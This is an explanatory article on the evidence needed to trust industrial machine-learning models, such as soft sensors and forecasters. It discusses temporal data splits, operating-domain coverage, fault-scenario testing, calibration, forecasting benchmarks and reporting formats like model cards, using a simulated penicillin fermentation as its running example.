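# Required Evidence for Industrial Machine-Learning Models: Temporal Data Splits, Operational Design Domain Coverage, Scenario Robustness and Calibration

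## Industrial models and the evidence that they will work

An industrial model is a machine-learning model that predicts, classifies or detects something about a physical process or machine, usually from sensor data. Engineers in factories, process plants and energy systems fit it to records of past operation, then run it on new readings as they arrive. Assurance means justifying confidence, with evidence that others can check, that a system will do what its makers claim in its intended use. This is hard for industrial models because the evidence comes from past records or a simulator, while the model has to work later, in a plant that has since changed.

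The common uses of industrial machine-learning models are soft sensing, forecasting, fault detection, visual inspection and predictive maintenance. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is slow or costly to measure from quantities that instruments measure continuously. In biological production, the target is often the concentration of cells, nutrient or product. Brunner, Siegl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, call such estimates the largest field of application for soft sensors. A forecasting model predicts how a quantity will develop, for example the electricity demand of a site over the next day. Fault detection looks for departures from normal operation in the process or an instrument. One way to detect a failing instrument is to predict its reading from the others and monitor the difference. Visual inspection classifies images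 of parts, or measurements taken from such images. Predictive maintenance estimates the condition of a machine so that it can be repaired before it breaks down.

The consequences of a wrong output depend on the decision based on it. If a quality estimate is off, the plant may make product below its limits, which it has to discard or treat again, or product well above them, which it can sell but which took more energy than necessary. *An Algorithm for Soft Sensor Development for a Class of Processes* counts both as a deterioration of production. A wrong output can also affect safety. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that the solids concentration a soft sensor estimates in a thickener, the tank where a mine's waste slurry settles, directly affects the safety of the waste store.

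The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied models that screen circuit boards after automatic optical inspection rejects them and before people recheck them. If the model holds back a good board, someone inspects it by hand, as they would have without the model. If it releases a defective board (a "slip"), the defect passes into later production steps. They therefore allowed at most 1% of defective boards to slip, and required only a 40% cut in the number of good boards that people recheck.

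### A soft sensor for penicillin

*Modern day monitoring and control challenges* (Goldrick, Duran-Villalobos et al., 2019) describes IndPenSim, a simulator built from the batch records of a 100,000-litre industrial penicillin fermentation. The process is fed-batch, which means that operators grow the fungus *Penicillium chrysogenum* in an initial charge and then keep adding sugar and other feeds until harvest. Instruments record temperature, pH, dissolved oxygen, vessel weight and off-gas composition every 12 minutes. The plant measures penicillin by laboratory assay every 12 hours, and each result takes 4 hours, so the operators' latest value is between 4 and 16 hours old. A typical 230-hour batch gives about 1,150 rows of sensor data but only 19 penicillin values.

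The soft sensor fills this gap. It estimates the penicillin concentration in grams per litre from the instrument readings and the settings of the feeds, air supply and cooling water. Zong and colleagues' version takes the last 120 readings of 23 variables, which cover one day at the simulator's interval. Engineers use the laboratory value as the reference for both training and evaluating the model.

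One of the control problems that Goldrick and colleagues pose is to choose when to harvest each batch so that the year's output is as large as possible. The simulated plant works 336 days a year and needs three days after each batch for cleaning and re-inoculation, so it completes about 26 batches, each of which should yield at least 2,000 kg. Harvesting too early wastes broth that is still productive, while harvesting too late occupies a vessel in which a fresh batch would produce more.

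Their figures give a sense of the accuracy this takes. In one simulated year the average batch yielded 2,882 kg and occupied the vessel for 302 hours, including cleaning, which is about 9.5 kg per hour. Another hour of fermentation is worthwhile only while the batch still gains more than that. In 100,000 litres, 9.5 kg per hour is a rise of roughly 0.1 g/L per hour, or a little over 1 g/L between two laboratory samples. A soft sensor with a constant offset of 1 g/L would misstate the yield by 100 kg but still give the right rate of gain, whereas an error that drifts by 1 g/L in half a day could reverse the decision on whether to continue the batch.

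### Training, validation and test data

Engineers usually divide their records into training, validation and test data. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, then use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as those with different inputs or algorithms. They don't use the test data until those choices are final, and they report the error on the test data. The separation matters because when engineers compare several versions on the same batches, the best version's lead is partly due to chance in those batches.

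A small experiment on real fermentations shows why the order of these steps matters. Zimmerleiter, Kager and colleagues (2019), in *Probeless non-invasive near-infrared spectroscopic bioprocess monitoring using microspectrometer technology*, estimated penicillin in 2.7-litre reactors from near-infrared spectra that two small sensors recorded through the glass wall. They fitted their models on one batch with 18 laboratory values and tested them on a batch produced two months later. In cross-validation within the first batch, where each sample is left out in turn and predicted from the rest, the best penicillin model combined both sensors. Its root-mean-square error was 1.38 g/L, against 1.57 g/L for the first sensor alone. On the later batch, the combined model's error was 2.95 g/L and the single sensor's was 1.66 g/L, the figure given in the abstract. An engineer who used cross-validation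 to choose between them before the second batch existed would have installed the model that was less accurate on that batch.

Even with an untouched test set, the test error estimates future performance only if the test data come from the same distribution as the data the model will meet in use. Let *P* be the distribution of the test data and *Q* the distribution of the data in use. The average test error estimates the expected error under *P*, and more test cases make that estimate more precise. The expected error in the plant, however, is the one under *Q*. If *P* and *Q* differ, more cases from *P* cannot measure the difference between the two errors.

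Such a difference between development data and data in use is called distribution shift. The inputs can change, as when operators start to feed sugar along a new profile. The relation between inputs and target can also change. If a new strain makes more penicillin from the same sugar, the estimate might be wrong even though every reading looks ordinary.

Two of the circuit-board models that Pfab and Rothering trained met both targets, on average over ten runs, when the test cases were a random sample from the same period as the training cases. But on five later slices of the same production data, the average share of defects that went undetected was between 5% and 15%.

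### What changes between the test and the use

Sensors can drift as they wear. In one of IndPenSim's simulated faults, the pH sensor begins to drift at about hour 50. The penicillin in the vessel stays much the same, but a soft sensor that uses pH as an input now receives a false value. The monitoring statistic that Goldrick and colleagues applied crossed its alarm limit only at hour 104.

Raw materials also change. According to Brunner and colleagues, a soft sensor deteriorates after events such as a switch to a new production strain or a seasonal change in the nutrient medium, until someone adds new training data and perhaps changes the model's structure.

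Maintenance can shift the measurements even when the process stays the same. IndPenSim's plant closes for 29 days a year, and after such a stop an instrument may be in a slightly different position or have a new calibration. Zimmerleiter and colleagues removed and reattached their sensors between the two batches. One of their models predicted the amount of fungus from the first sensor alone, and its error rose from 2.19 g/L in cross-validation to 10.51 g/L on the later batch, mainly because of an offset and a slightly wrong slope. It is uncertain whether the reattachment caused this, since the two batches also started with different amounts of fungus.

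The penicillin data are most useful for studying a change to a new operating mode. *Data for: Modern day monitoring and control challenges* (Goldrick, 2019) contains 100 simulated batches: 30 that follow a fixed recipe, 30 that operators steer by hand, 30 under an automatic controller that uses Raman spectroscopy (a measurement based on scattered laser light), and 10 with faults. Zong and colleagues trained several kinds of model only on 29 recipe batches and tested them on the other conditions. Two of the models were an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table gives their mean absolute errors before any correction; the dataset records penicillin in g/L.

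| Test condition | Batches | LSTM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as in training | 1 | 0.865 | 1.345 |
| Operator control | 2 | 2.442 | 0.860 |
| Raman-assisted control | 2 | 1.470 | 1.127 |
| Process faults | 10 | 3.070 | 3.212 |

On the familiar recipe, the LSTM is clearly the better model. Under operator control, its error nearly triples, while XGBoost does no worse than before. With only one and two batches tested, the ranking might differ on others. Still, anyone who had only the first row would have chosen the LSTM for a plant whose operators adjust the feeds by hand, without knowing that its error had risen under those conditions.

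The last row points to another difficulty, the small number of failures that plants record. The ten faulty batches exist because the simulator's makers added the faults. For example, a real plant running 26 batches a year would record a fault that affects one batch in 50 about once every two years. About 99% of the cases in the circuit-board data are false calls, so even a large file contains few true defects for testing a model.

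These changes accumulate. *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data* describes a soft sensor for product impurity that developers had built on data from four years earlier. When they ran it unchanged on the most recent two years of data, both its error against the 12-hourly laboratory values and a statistic computed from its inputs exceeded their limits after 4,000 hours (about five and a half months).

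### Four kinds of evidence

A single test score leaves several questions about a model unanswered. Four kinds of evidence address them: temporal data splits, operational design domain coverage, scenario robustness and calibration. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) combine all four in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, a proposed reporting protocol for industrial time-series models.

In a temporal split, engineers train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones. For the penicillin soft sensor, they could train on three years of batches and test on the fourth. This checks whether the model would have worked in the period after it was built. The split also prevents some forms of leakage, in which the model receives information during development that it would not have in use.

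A model's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. For penicillin production, the ODD might include the strain, the ranges of temperature and feed rate, the permitted control modes and the types of sensor. ODD coverage is the extent to which data or tests represent those conditions.

To show how a model performs in difficult scenarios, engineers need a scenario catalogue, which is a documented set of recorded or simulated conditions, such as a drifting pH sensor or an interrupted sugar feed. They run the model on each one and report the degradation, meaning how much the error increases compared with the error on undisturbed test data.

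Calibrated uncertainty concerns individual predictions. A model may predict an interval, say 21 to 25 g/L, instead of a single number, and give a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. Calibration is the agreement between this stated uncertainty and observed frequency. For intervals, it is measured by interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside, which should be close to 90% in this example. Calibration shows how far an operator can rely on the stated margin of error when deciding whether to harvest now or wait for the laboratory result.

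### The model and the system around it

In their basic form, all four kinds of evidence describe a model. The system that acts on the plant also includes the instruments, the data links, the software that prepares the readings, the display or controller that receives the estimate, and the people who respond to it. Brunner and colleagues point out that a soft sensor needs communication between the instruments and the control system to give online estimates, and that every data preparation step used in development must also run live. A model with an excellent test score can fail in the plant because a data link keeps repeating an old value, and a mediocre model may do no harm if the operators always wait for a laboratory result before they harvest.

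In IndPenSim, Goldrick and colleagues built a second soft sensor, for phenylacetic acid, an ingredient that the fungus needs to make penicillin, and let a controller set the feed of the acid from its estimates. The raw estimates fluctuated too quickly for the controller, so they first averaged three values at a time. In a simulated year with this arrangement, none of the 26 batches fell below 2,000 kg, whereas each of the five earlier simulated years had between two and eight such batches. This result depended on the soft sensor, the averaging, the controller and the process together, so the soft sensor's error on a test batch could not have predicted it. Such an arrangement also creates a feedback loop, because once a controller acts on the estimates, their errors alter the process and therefore the readings used for the next estimates. Windmann and colleagues state that their protocol documents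 the model and leaves the integrated system to a wider quality and risk framework.

### Four views of what to require

There are four views of how a plant should gain confidence in an industrial model. The first is that it should rely on common benchmarks, public datasets on which everyone scores models by the same procedure. The second is that every model should have a test on later data, ODD coverage, scenario tests and calibrated uncertainty before anyone trusts it. The third is that engineers should build a safety argument, starting with a claim about the whole system, such as that it will not cause the loss of a batch, and working out which evidence that claim needs. The fourth is that the most important evidence comes from operation, where engineers watch the model in the plant and widen or withdraw its use accordingly.

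## The case for common benchmarks

Vendors of forecasting models often test their products on different data and with different error measures, so a plant that wants to buy a model can't compare their scores. A common benchmark sets the same data and error measure for everyone. The resulting scores, or benchmark report, are mainly useful for comparing models.

Such benchmarks have become more important with time-series foundation models. Developers pre-train these forecasting models on many series, and users apply them to new series with little further training or none ("zero-shot"). Since the same model may forecast shop sales, river levels and the pressure in an oil well, it makes sense to test it in many fields at once. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) complained in *GIFT-Eval* that these models "lack a unified, diverse benchmark for fair comparison". Developers split their data inconsistently,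 which made results hard to compare and risked letting test data into training.

The benchmark they built has 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations. Different sampling intervals and forecast lengths turn the datasets into 97 test configurations, and the last 10% of each dataset is for testing. Its successors include *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which has 100 tasks, 46 of them with extra inputs such as prices or promotions. *It's TIME* (2026) adds 50 fresh datasets and aims at "aligning forecasting configurations with real-world operational requirements". *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) lists two more from this year, TS-Arena and TempusBench.

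The builders offer these benchmarks mainly as tools for developing and comparing models. There are good arguments for the stronger view that a plant can base its confidence in a model on them.

### What a shared test offers

A common benchmark limits selective reporting. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and looked for small subsets that favored each method. Selecting four datasets, which they describe as the usual number in published studies, could make 46% of the methods rank first and 77% rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

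*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can make a bad method look good. It tests an obviously bad idea, which is to discard the first quarter of each series before comparing them with an ordinary distance measure. This method beat the baseline on all twenty of the datasets selected for reporting. The paper points out that outsiders have almost no way of knowing whether researchers picked a subset fairly. A benchmark on which everyone must report every task removes most of the freedom to pick favorable results, although developers can still choose which benchmarks to mention.

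A test on the plant's own data is open to the same doubt, since the vendor may be the only party that has seen the test data or run the test. Such tests are also often small. Suppose a plant compares two equally good penicillin soft sensors on three batches. There is a one-in-four chance that the same sensor wins on all three, which would look like a clear result.

Averaging over many series makes such accidents less likely, and it lets the builders measure how much the results still depend on chance. Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their 100 tasks and repeated each comparison between models. Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, kept its lead over every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, in second and third place, were too close to separate. When the team gave each domain equal weight, the ranking hardly changed.

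A plant can consult a public leaderboard for free before it has collected or shared any data of its own, and the top model may need no further training. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 reduced the error of probabilistic forecasts by 47% on average relative to a simple baseline. The best of the models trained separately for each task reduced it by 32% and took about 830 seconds per 100 series, while Chronos-2 took less than one second.

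People who build benchmarks can also have a stake in the results. Gerald Woo, first author on the Moirai paper, also co-authored GIFT-Eval, and most of the fev-bench team worked on Chronos-2. Both models do well on these benchmarks. But the data and code are public, so anyone who doubts a ranking can rerun the benchmark, which is rarely possible with a vendor's private test.

### How a benchmark score is made

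Errors in grams per litre and errors in megawatts can't go into one average, so benchmark builders first remove the units. A common measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For a single series, it is the average absolute error over the forecast period divided by a scale *a*:

MASE = (1/*H*) Σ |*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ| / *a*

Here *H* is the number of steps forecast, *y*ₜ is the true value and *ŷ*ₜ is the forecast. The scale *a* is the average absolute difference between each past value in the series and the value one season (*m* steps) earlier.

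The next step is to compare the model with a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the values from the last season. For example, it predicts that electricity demand at 3 p.m. tomorrow will equal demand at 3 p.m. today. If the series has no regular cycle, the season length *m* is 1 and the forecast repeats the latest reading. Dividing the model's MASE by that of the seasonal-naive forecast gives the normalised score, nMASE. A value of 0.7 means that the model's error is 30% lower than the naive forecast's, and a value above 1 means that the naive forecast is more accurate.

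Probabilistic forecasts have a similar score, nCRPS, based on the continuous ranked probability score. Evaluators often approximate it from nine quantiles, the values that the model predicts the outcome will stay below with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The penalty for errors differs by quantile. For the 90% quantile, for example, each unit by which the true value exceeds the forecast adds nine times as much penalty as each unit by which it falls short. Evaluators add up the penalties and again divide by the naive forecast's score.

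Finally, a benchmark has to combine the ratios from all tasks into one number, usually with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios. If a model halves the naive forecast's error on one task and doubles it on another, the ordinary average of ½ and 2 is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the naive forecast. But if the naive forecast is scored against the model instead, the average is again 1.25, so each appears worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Shchur and colleagues note that it also makes the ranking independent of the baseline, because changing the baseline multiplies every model's score by the same factor.

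The same arithmetic can hide a failure. In this illustration, two models forecast data from nine sources, including a penicillin plant.

| Source | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight other sources | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Penicillin plant | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean of all nine | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Model A ranks first even though its error at the penicillin plant is 80% higher than the naive forecast's and more than twice model B's. The ratio of its error to the naive forecast's is three times as high there as elsewhere, but this raises its overall score by only 13%. In a benchmark with 97 equally weighted tasks, tripling the ratio on one task would raise the score by about 1%.

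Aksu and colleagues also ranked the models on each configuration and averaged the ranks "to avoid skew from any single dataset". This is sensible for a general comparison, but a plant operator may be interested in exactly one dataset. That matters because the best models varied across the benchmark's seven domains, none of which is manufacturing. The foundation models Moirai and Chronos did best in most domains, but in transport and in web and cloud operations the leaders were mostly networks trained on the data in question.

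### IND-Eval: a benchmark of industrial data

In October 2026, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues at Cognite, an industrial software company, published *IND-Eval*, a benchmark of 187 forecasting tasks from nine public industrial sources. Six of the sources form an "industrial core", and the other three were already in the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Forecasts for the core sources reach from five minutes to about two days ahead, whereas most of those in GIFT-Eval extend beyond a day. On average, 75% of the tasks from an industrial source require forecasts of several related quantities at once, compared with 21% for a source in GIFT-Eval.

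The team compared three foundation models without further training: Chronos-2, TiRex-2 from NX-AI, and Google's TimesFM-3, which had come out at the end of August. Each received at most 4,096 past readings. The table gives the normalised errors, with the lowest for each measure in each row in bold. The bottom row is a geometric mean that weights every source equally, so that the tablet data, which make up 75 of the 187 tasks, don't dominate.

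| Source | nMASE: Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 | nCRPS: Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wells (3W) | 0.847 | 0.837 | **0.756** | 0.749 | 0.786 | **0.690** |
| Offshore drilling (NEATS) | 0.915 | **0.899** | 0.924 | 0.516 | 0.551 | **0.494** |
| Multiphase flow rig (PRONTO) | 0.754 | 0.957 | **0.617** | 0.569 | 0.719 | **0.473** |
| Microgrid (Mesa del Sol) | 0.864 | 0.901 | **0.841** | 0.948 | 0.542 | **0.481** |
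| Tablet compression | 0.744 | 0.736 | **0.729** | 0.324 | 0.321 | **0.318** |
| Metro train air unit (MetroPT-3) | 0.409 | 0.394 | **0.354** | 0.322 | 0.322 | **0.277** |
| Electricity transformers (ETT) | 0.853 | 0.856 | **0.836** | 0.674 | 0.692 | **0.649** |
| Electricity meters | **0.680** | 0.723 | 0.699 | **0.545** | 0.590 | 0.558 |
| Solar plants | 0.891 | 0.911 | **0.869** | **0.478** | 0.523 | 0.482 |
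| All nine sources | 0.755 | 0.779 | **0.713** | 0.539 | 0.537 | **0.473** |

TimesFM-3 has the lowest overall error of the three models in IND-Eval and leads on seven of the nine sources under each measure. The order of the three models stays the same when only the six core sources are counted. This supports the view that rankings transfer, since a plant that chose TimesFM-3 for its average error would have had the best of the three models on most of these sources. The model's developers also report first place among pre-trained models on three general benchmarks, but such claims are hard to verify because, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports, only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets had never appeared in any model's pre-training data.

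The overall ranking does not hold for every data source. On the drilling data, TimesFM-3 has the highest nMASE of the three models, and its error is only 8% below that of the naive forecast, which repeats the latest reading, compared with 29% below overall. Chronos-2 has an nCRPS of 0.539 across all sources but 0.948 on the microgrid data, where it is almost no better than the naive forecast and the other two models roughly halve the naive error. Without the microgrid data, Chronos-2 averages 0.50 and TiRex-2 0.54, which would put Chronos-2 second instead of TiRex-2.

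Haugland and colleagues also found that scores vary more between sources than between models. Two sources differ on average by 0.18 in nMASE and 0.19 in nCRPS, while two models on the same source differ by 0.05 and 0.08. So for an operator who knows only a model's average score, the uncertainty about how it will do on the plant's own data is larger than the typical gap between competing models. Part of the difference between sources comes from the baseline. A ratio of 0.354 on the metro train data may mean that TimesFM-3 forecasts the air unit well, or that repeating the last reading works particularly badly there.

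A second experiment in the same work gives less support to the idea that rankings transfer. The team trained three versions of a forecasting model entirely on simulated series. The first used a general simulator. The second used a simulator with added oscillations, meant to resemble two problems in offshore wells, flow instability and severe slugging (alternating surges of liquid and gas). The third used an equal mixture of data from both simulators.

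| Simulated training data | nMASE, 54 GIFT-Eval tasks | nMASE, severe slugging | nMASE, flow instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.794** | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| With oscillations | 1.137 | 0.668 | 0.698 |
| Equal mixture | 0.826 | **0.639** | **0.677** |

The general version was the best of the versions on the GIFT-Eval tasks but had the largest error on both well problems. The version with oscillations did worse than the naive forecast on GIFT-Eval but better than the general one on the wells. The evidence is thin, since the team trained each version only once and chose both the well problems and the simulator after looking at preliminary results on the same data. But it shows that a ranking can reverse when some of the models are specialised, as they often are in industry. The main comparison could not reveal this because it included only general-purpose models, with no classical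 or fine-tuned ones.

### Ranked first and still unfit

A ranking is relative, but a plant needs a certain accuracy in its own units. When the penicillin batch is nearly ready to harvest, a forecast that repeats the latest laboratory result will be off by about 1.1 g/L at the next one. Nobody has tested the three models on this task, but as an illustration, if each matched its average nMASE in IND-Eval, their errors would be between 0.8 and 0.9 g/L. None would be accurate enough if the harvest decision required an error below 0.3 g/L. If 1 g/L were enough, all three would do, and the plant might as well choose the cheapest.

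The benchmark task may also differ from the plant's. GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and IND-Eval all test forecasting, in which the model receives past values of the quantity it predicts, but a soft sensor rarely has recent values. Shchur and colleagues left data with intervals of less than a minute out of fev-bench because such data, including data from industrial sensors, is usually used for anomaly detection and classification. A measure that treats errors in both directions alike also can't show whether a circuit-board model meets its 1% limit on missed defects.

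Even among forecasting tasks, the ranking of methods can change with details such as how far ahead they forecast. In a results table from *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, Chronos-2 ranks first of twelve methods by root-mean-square error when forecasting seven steps ahead, but eighth at 72 steps, behind a simple moving average and the classical statistical method ARIMA.

To clean the data for IND-Eval, Haugland and colleagues removed oil-well channels that were frozen or full of spikes, masked invalid codes in the microgrid data and cut four reported air leaks from the metro train records. They also dropped oil-well windows in which every channel stayed nearly flat, using a rule that takes into account data from the period to be forecast. This cleaning is reasonable for comparing models, since a frozen channel is a poor test of forecasting. But a plant must also run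 its model on days with leaks and frozen sensors, and the scores do not measure how well Chronos-2 or its rivals handle such faults.

The benchmarks' builders acknowledge these limits. Shchur and colleagues warn that models may perform differently on specialised tasks. Haugland and colleagues write that aggregate scores can mislead a plant's choice of model, "with potential safety consequences". They also say they have not checked their task definitions with the people who operate the equipment. They suggest that IND-Eval could support the intended-purpose testing that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but they do not claim that a good score shows that a system complies with the law or is ready for use.

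### Model cards and FactSheets

The documentation that comes with a model could include some of what a ranking leaves out. The two best-known general formats were proposed in 2018. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

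The section on factors is the most relevant to a plant. It lists the conditions under which performance may vary, including the environment and the instruments that record the input, and the quantitative analyses give separate results for each. The proposal's examples concern people and cameras, but the idea is easy to apply to a plant. A card for the penicillin soft sensor could report its error by control mode and by type of pH probe, and state that nobody should use it with a new strain. An average over nine sources can't show these details.

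The card's author decides whether to include them, because the author chooses the factors, the metrics and the test data. Mitchell and colleagues describe their sections as "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", and say that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests like those behind the datasheets of electronic components. A vendor can therefore fill in every section for the penicillin soft sensor without testing it on a drifting probe.

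*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) builds on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers a complete AI service, which may combine several models, because safe components can still make an unsafe system. The supplier describes the intended use, the test data, the method, the results and the expected performance on data with a different distribution. The supplier may add test results later but not delete any, so bad results stay on record.

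Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers who set their own tests might choose flattering conditions, and that someone should therefore codify the metrics and the test conditions. Their own form does not codify either. It is voluntary and leaves the testing to suppliers, who can skip any question they consider inapplicable. Arnold and colleagues also wanted a test protocol to include a model's sensitivity to distribution shift, but they knew of no standard for testing this.

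## The case for a fixed list of evidence

Model cards and FactSheets leave the choice of tests to the supplier. The second view of assurance is that every industrial model should instead come with the same kinds of evidence. The most complete proposal of this kind is the Industrial AI Robustness Card (IARC), which Windmann and colleagues put forward in December 2025. It consists of a document with required fields and a procedure for taking the measurements that go in them. The card is meant for any task on industrial time series, so the developers of a soft sensor, a demand forecast and a fault detector would all fill in the same fields.

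### Requirements without a method

Windmann and colleagues argue for a fixed list mainly because regulations and standards require robust models without specifying how to measure robustness. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness. An engineer couldn't use it to decide whether the test should include a pH probe that drifts by 0.2. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15.

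Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), however, the European standard on robustness is "highly generic" and only gives an overview of methods for neural networks. It therefore doesn't cover tree-based models such as XGBoost. The paper warns that providers must interpret the requirement themselves and may do so arbitrarily.

ISO/IEC has drafted a third part of its series on the robustness of neural networks, and the draft's introduction includes time series among the intended types of data. DIN, the German standards body, has a specification that covers both natural disturbances of a signal and deliberate attacks. Under this specification, an organisation first works out requirements for its own AI risks, then analyses threats, then analyses impact, and finally evaluates robustness. This gives engineers an order of work, but they still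 have to decide which disturbances matter and how strong to make them.

The lack of a method may also slow the use of AI in industry. *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (2024), a review led by Windmann, lists ensuring trustworthy AI among the main obstacles to adoption, along with system integration, data problems and workforce concerns.

Other researchers had already proposed documentation for the same purpose. Brajovic and Huber, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, designed four cards covering the use case, data, model development and operation. Their cards refer developers to relevant standards, software and publications. The IARC covers less of the model life cycle but specifies the measurements themselves.

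### Why every model should have the same list

A fixed list makes omissions visible. Suppose a vendor chooses its own tests and its report doesn't mention sensor drift. The plant can't tell whether drift is irrelevant to the model, whether nobody thought of it, or whether the vendor ran the test and left out a bad result. If the report has a required field for drift, the vendor has to give a result, explain why the test doesn't apply, or leave a blank that even a buyer with no training in machine learning will notice.

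A fixed list also makes results easier to reproduce. *Picid* (Telyatnikov, Theiler and colleagues, 2026) reports that published results for models that predict the condition of machines are often hard to compare because researchers leave key choices implicit or make them ad hoc. These choices include how to split and prepare the data, cut it into time windows and measure the error. The Picid software makes each choice explicit. A card does the same in writing for a single model.

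The argument for including scenarios in the list is that good results on ordinary data can hide weaknesses. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) makes this argument for forecasting models, using eight fault scenarios and reporting the error on clean data separately from the error during faults. *Towards a machine learning operations (MLOps) soft sensor* makes it for an LSTM soft sensor on the penicillin data, arguing that an unseen test set is not enough because a model can deteriorate quickly in production. It therefore uses batches 91 to 100, the ten with process faults, to see how the soft sensor performs under changed conditions.

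Testing on faults is of limited use if the report averages the results over them. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) compares four forecasting models on data from 12 meters with artificial disturbances added. It uses AUROC and AUPRC to measure how well each model detected the disturbances. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed reading gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises the share of alarms that are real as the alarm threshold changes, which makes it more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when disturbances are rare.

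| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | **0.724** | 0.158 |
| Chronos-T5 tiny | 0.722 | 0.146 |
| LightGBM | 0.704 | **0.164** |
| Ridge regression | 0.685 | 0.155 |

TimesFM had the lowest forecast errors and the highest AUROC, but LightGBM, which combines decision trees, had the highest AUPRC. For a plant, it matters more that the overall figures mix very different kinds of disturbance. The models detected missing data perfectly because the researchers' test design made those readings trivial to separate. Sudden spikes and drops were fairly easy to detect. Every model had a low AUPRC on delayed responses, flat or stuck signals, and distorted seasonal patterns. An operator worried about a stuck sensor needs that last result, which the overall score doesn't show.

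Industrial bodies have made a related argument for structured tests by someone other than the supplier. In *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), HVM Catapult, a British manufacturing research organisation, uses case studies to argue that independent assessment can reveal failures and risks in AI systems. The document advocates such testing, so its case studies don't show how often a structured test finds nothing new. HVM Catapult also wants industry to validate whole systems, whereas the IARC covers the model.

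### The protocol

The protocol begins with records of data quality and reproducibility. For the penicillin soft sensor, these could include the number of missing readings, the age of each laboratory value and the batches the engineers excluded. Another engineer also needs to know the exact versions of the data, code and model to repeat the test.

The developers then divide the data by time or by group, with purge gaps where neighbouring records could link the two sides. The example card for the penicillin soft sensor gives the window as "90 → 30", which presumably means 90 readings in and 30 estimates out. At the simulator's 12-minute interval, that is 18 hours of input and 6 hours of output. If the windows advance one reading at a time, each shares 119 of its 120 time steps with the next, so a random split would put many near-copies of the training windows into the test set. Engineers who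 cut one long record in two can avoid this by dropping the 119 windows that straddle the cut. A group split that keeps each batch whole also avoids it, if no window runs from one batch into the next.

The ODD is useful only if someone can check whether a batch falls inside it. "Normal production" is too vague for that. A better definition might be "the current strain, a pH between 6.4 and 6.6, and feeding by recipe or by an operator" (an illustration, not the text of the card). A program can check the pH from the readings, but it has to get the strain from the batch record.

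The next item is the scenario catalogue. For faults of adjustable severity, the IARC draws on *Quantifying Robustness* (2025), an earlier framework that Windmann also led. It adds disturbances such as noise or sensor drift to recorded data, measures how much the forecasts worsen, and combines the results into a standardised score. *Quantifying Robustness* uses this score to compare recurrent, convolutional, attention-based and other kinds of neural network. Testing at several severities lets engineers see whether a model's error rises gradually or jumps at some point, which a test at one severity can't show.

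No catalogue of tests can be complete. A soft sensor with 23 inputs, four kinds of fault per input and three levels of severity has 276 possible tests with one faulty input. Testing two faulty inputs together adds more than 36,000, because there are 253 pairs of inputs and each pair has 144 combinations of fault and severity. Computers could run many of these tests, but nobody would read all the results, so the developers have to choose which tests to run.

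Distribution diagnostics measure how much later data differ from the training data. One common statistic for a single input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares the share of readings below each value *x*:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of training readings at or below *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share in the later data. If 90% of the pH readings in training were at most 6.55 but only 60% of the later ones are, *D* is at least 0.3. Engineers can calculate *D* without any laboratory values, so they can use it to monitor the model in use as well as to describe the test data. *D* doesn't show whether the estimates have become worse, because the relation between the readings and the penicillin can change while every *D* stays small.

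The uncertainty metrics include the coverage and average width of the model's intervals. Coverage needs to be read together with width, since an interval from 0 to 60 g/L would contain almost every penicillin value but be useless to an operator.

Finally, the developers recompute every performance and uncertainty metric for each scenario. This is the most demanding requirement in the protocol. The report then has a row of figures for each difficult condition instead of a single row.

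### How the parts depend on one another

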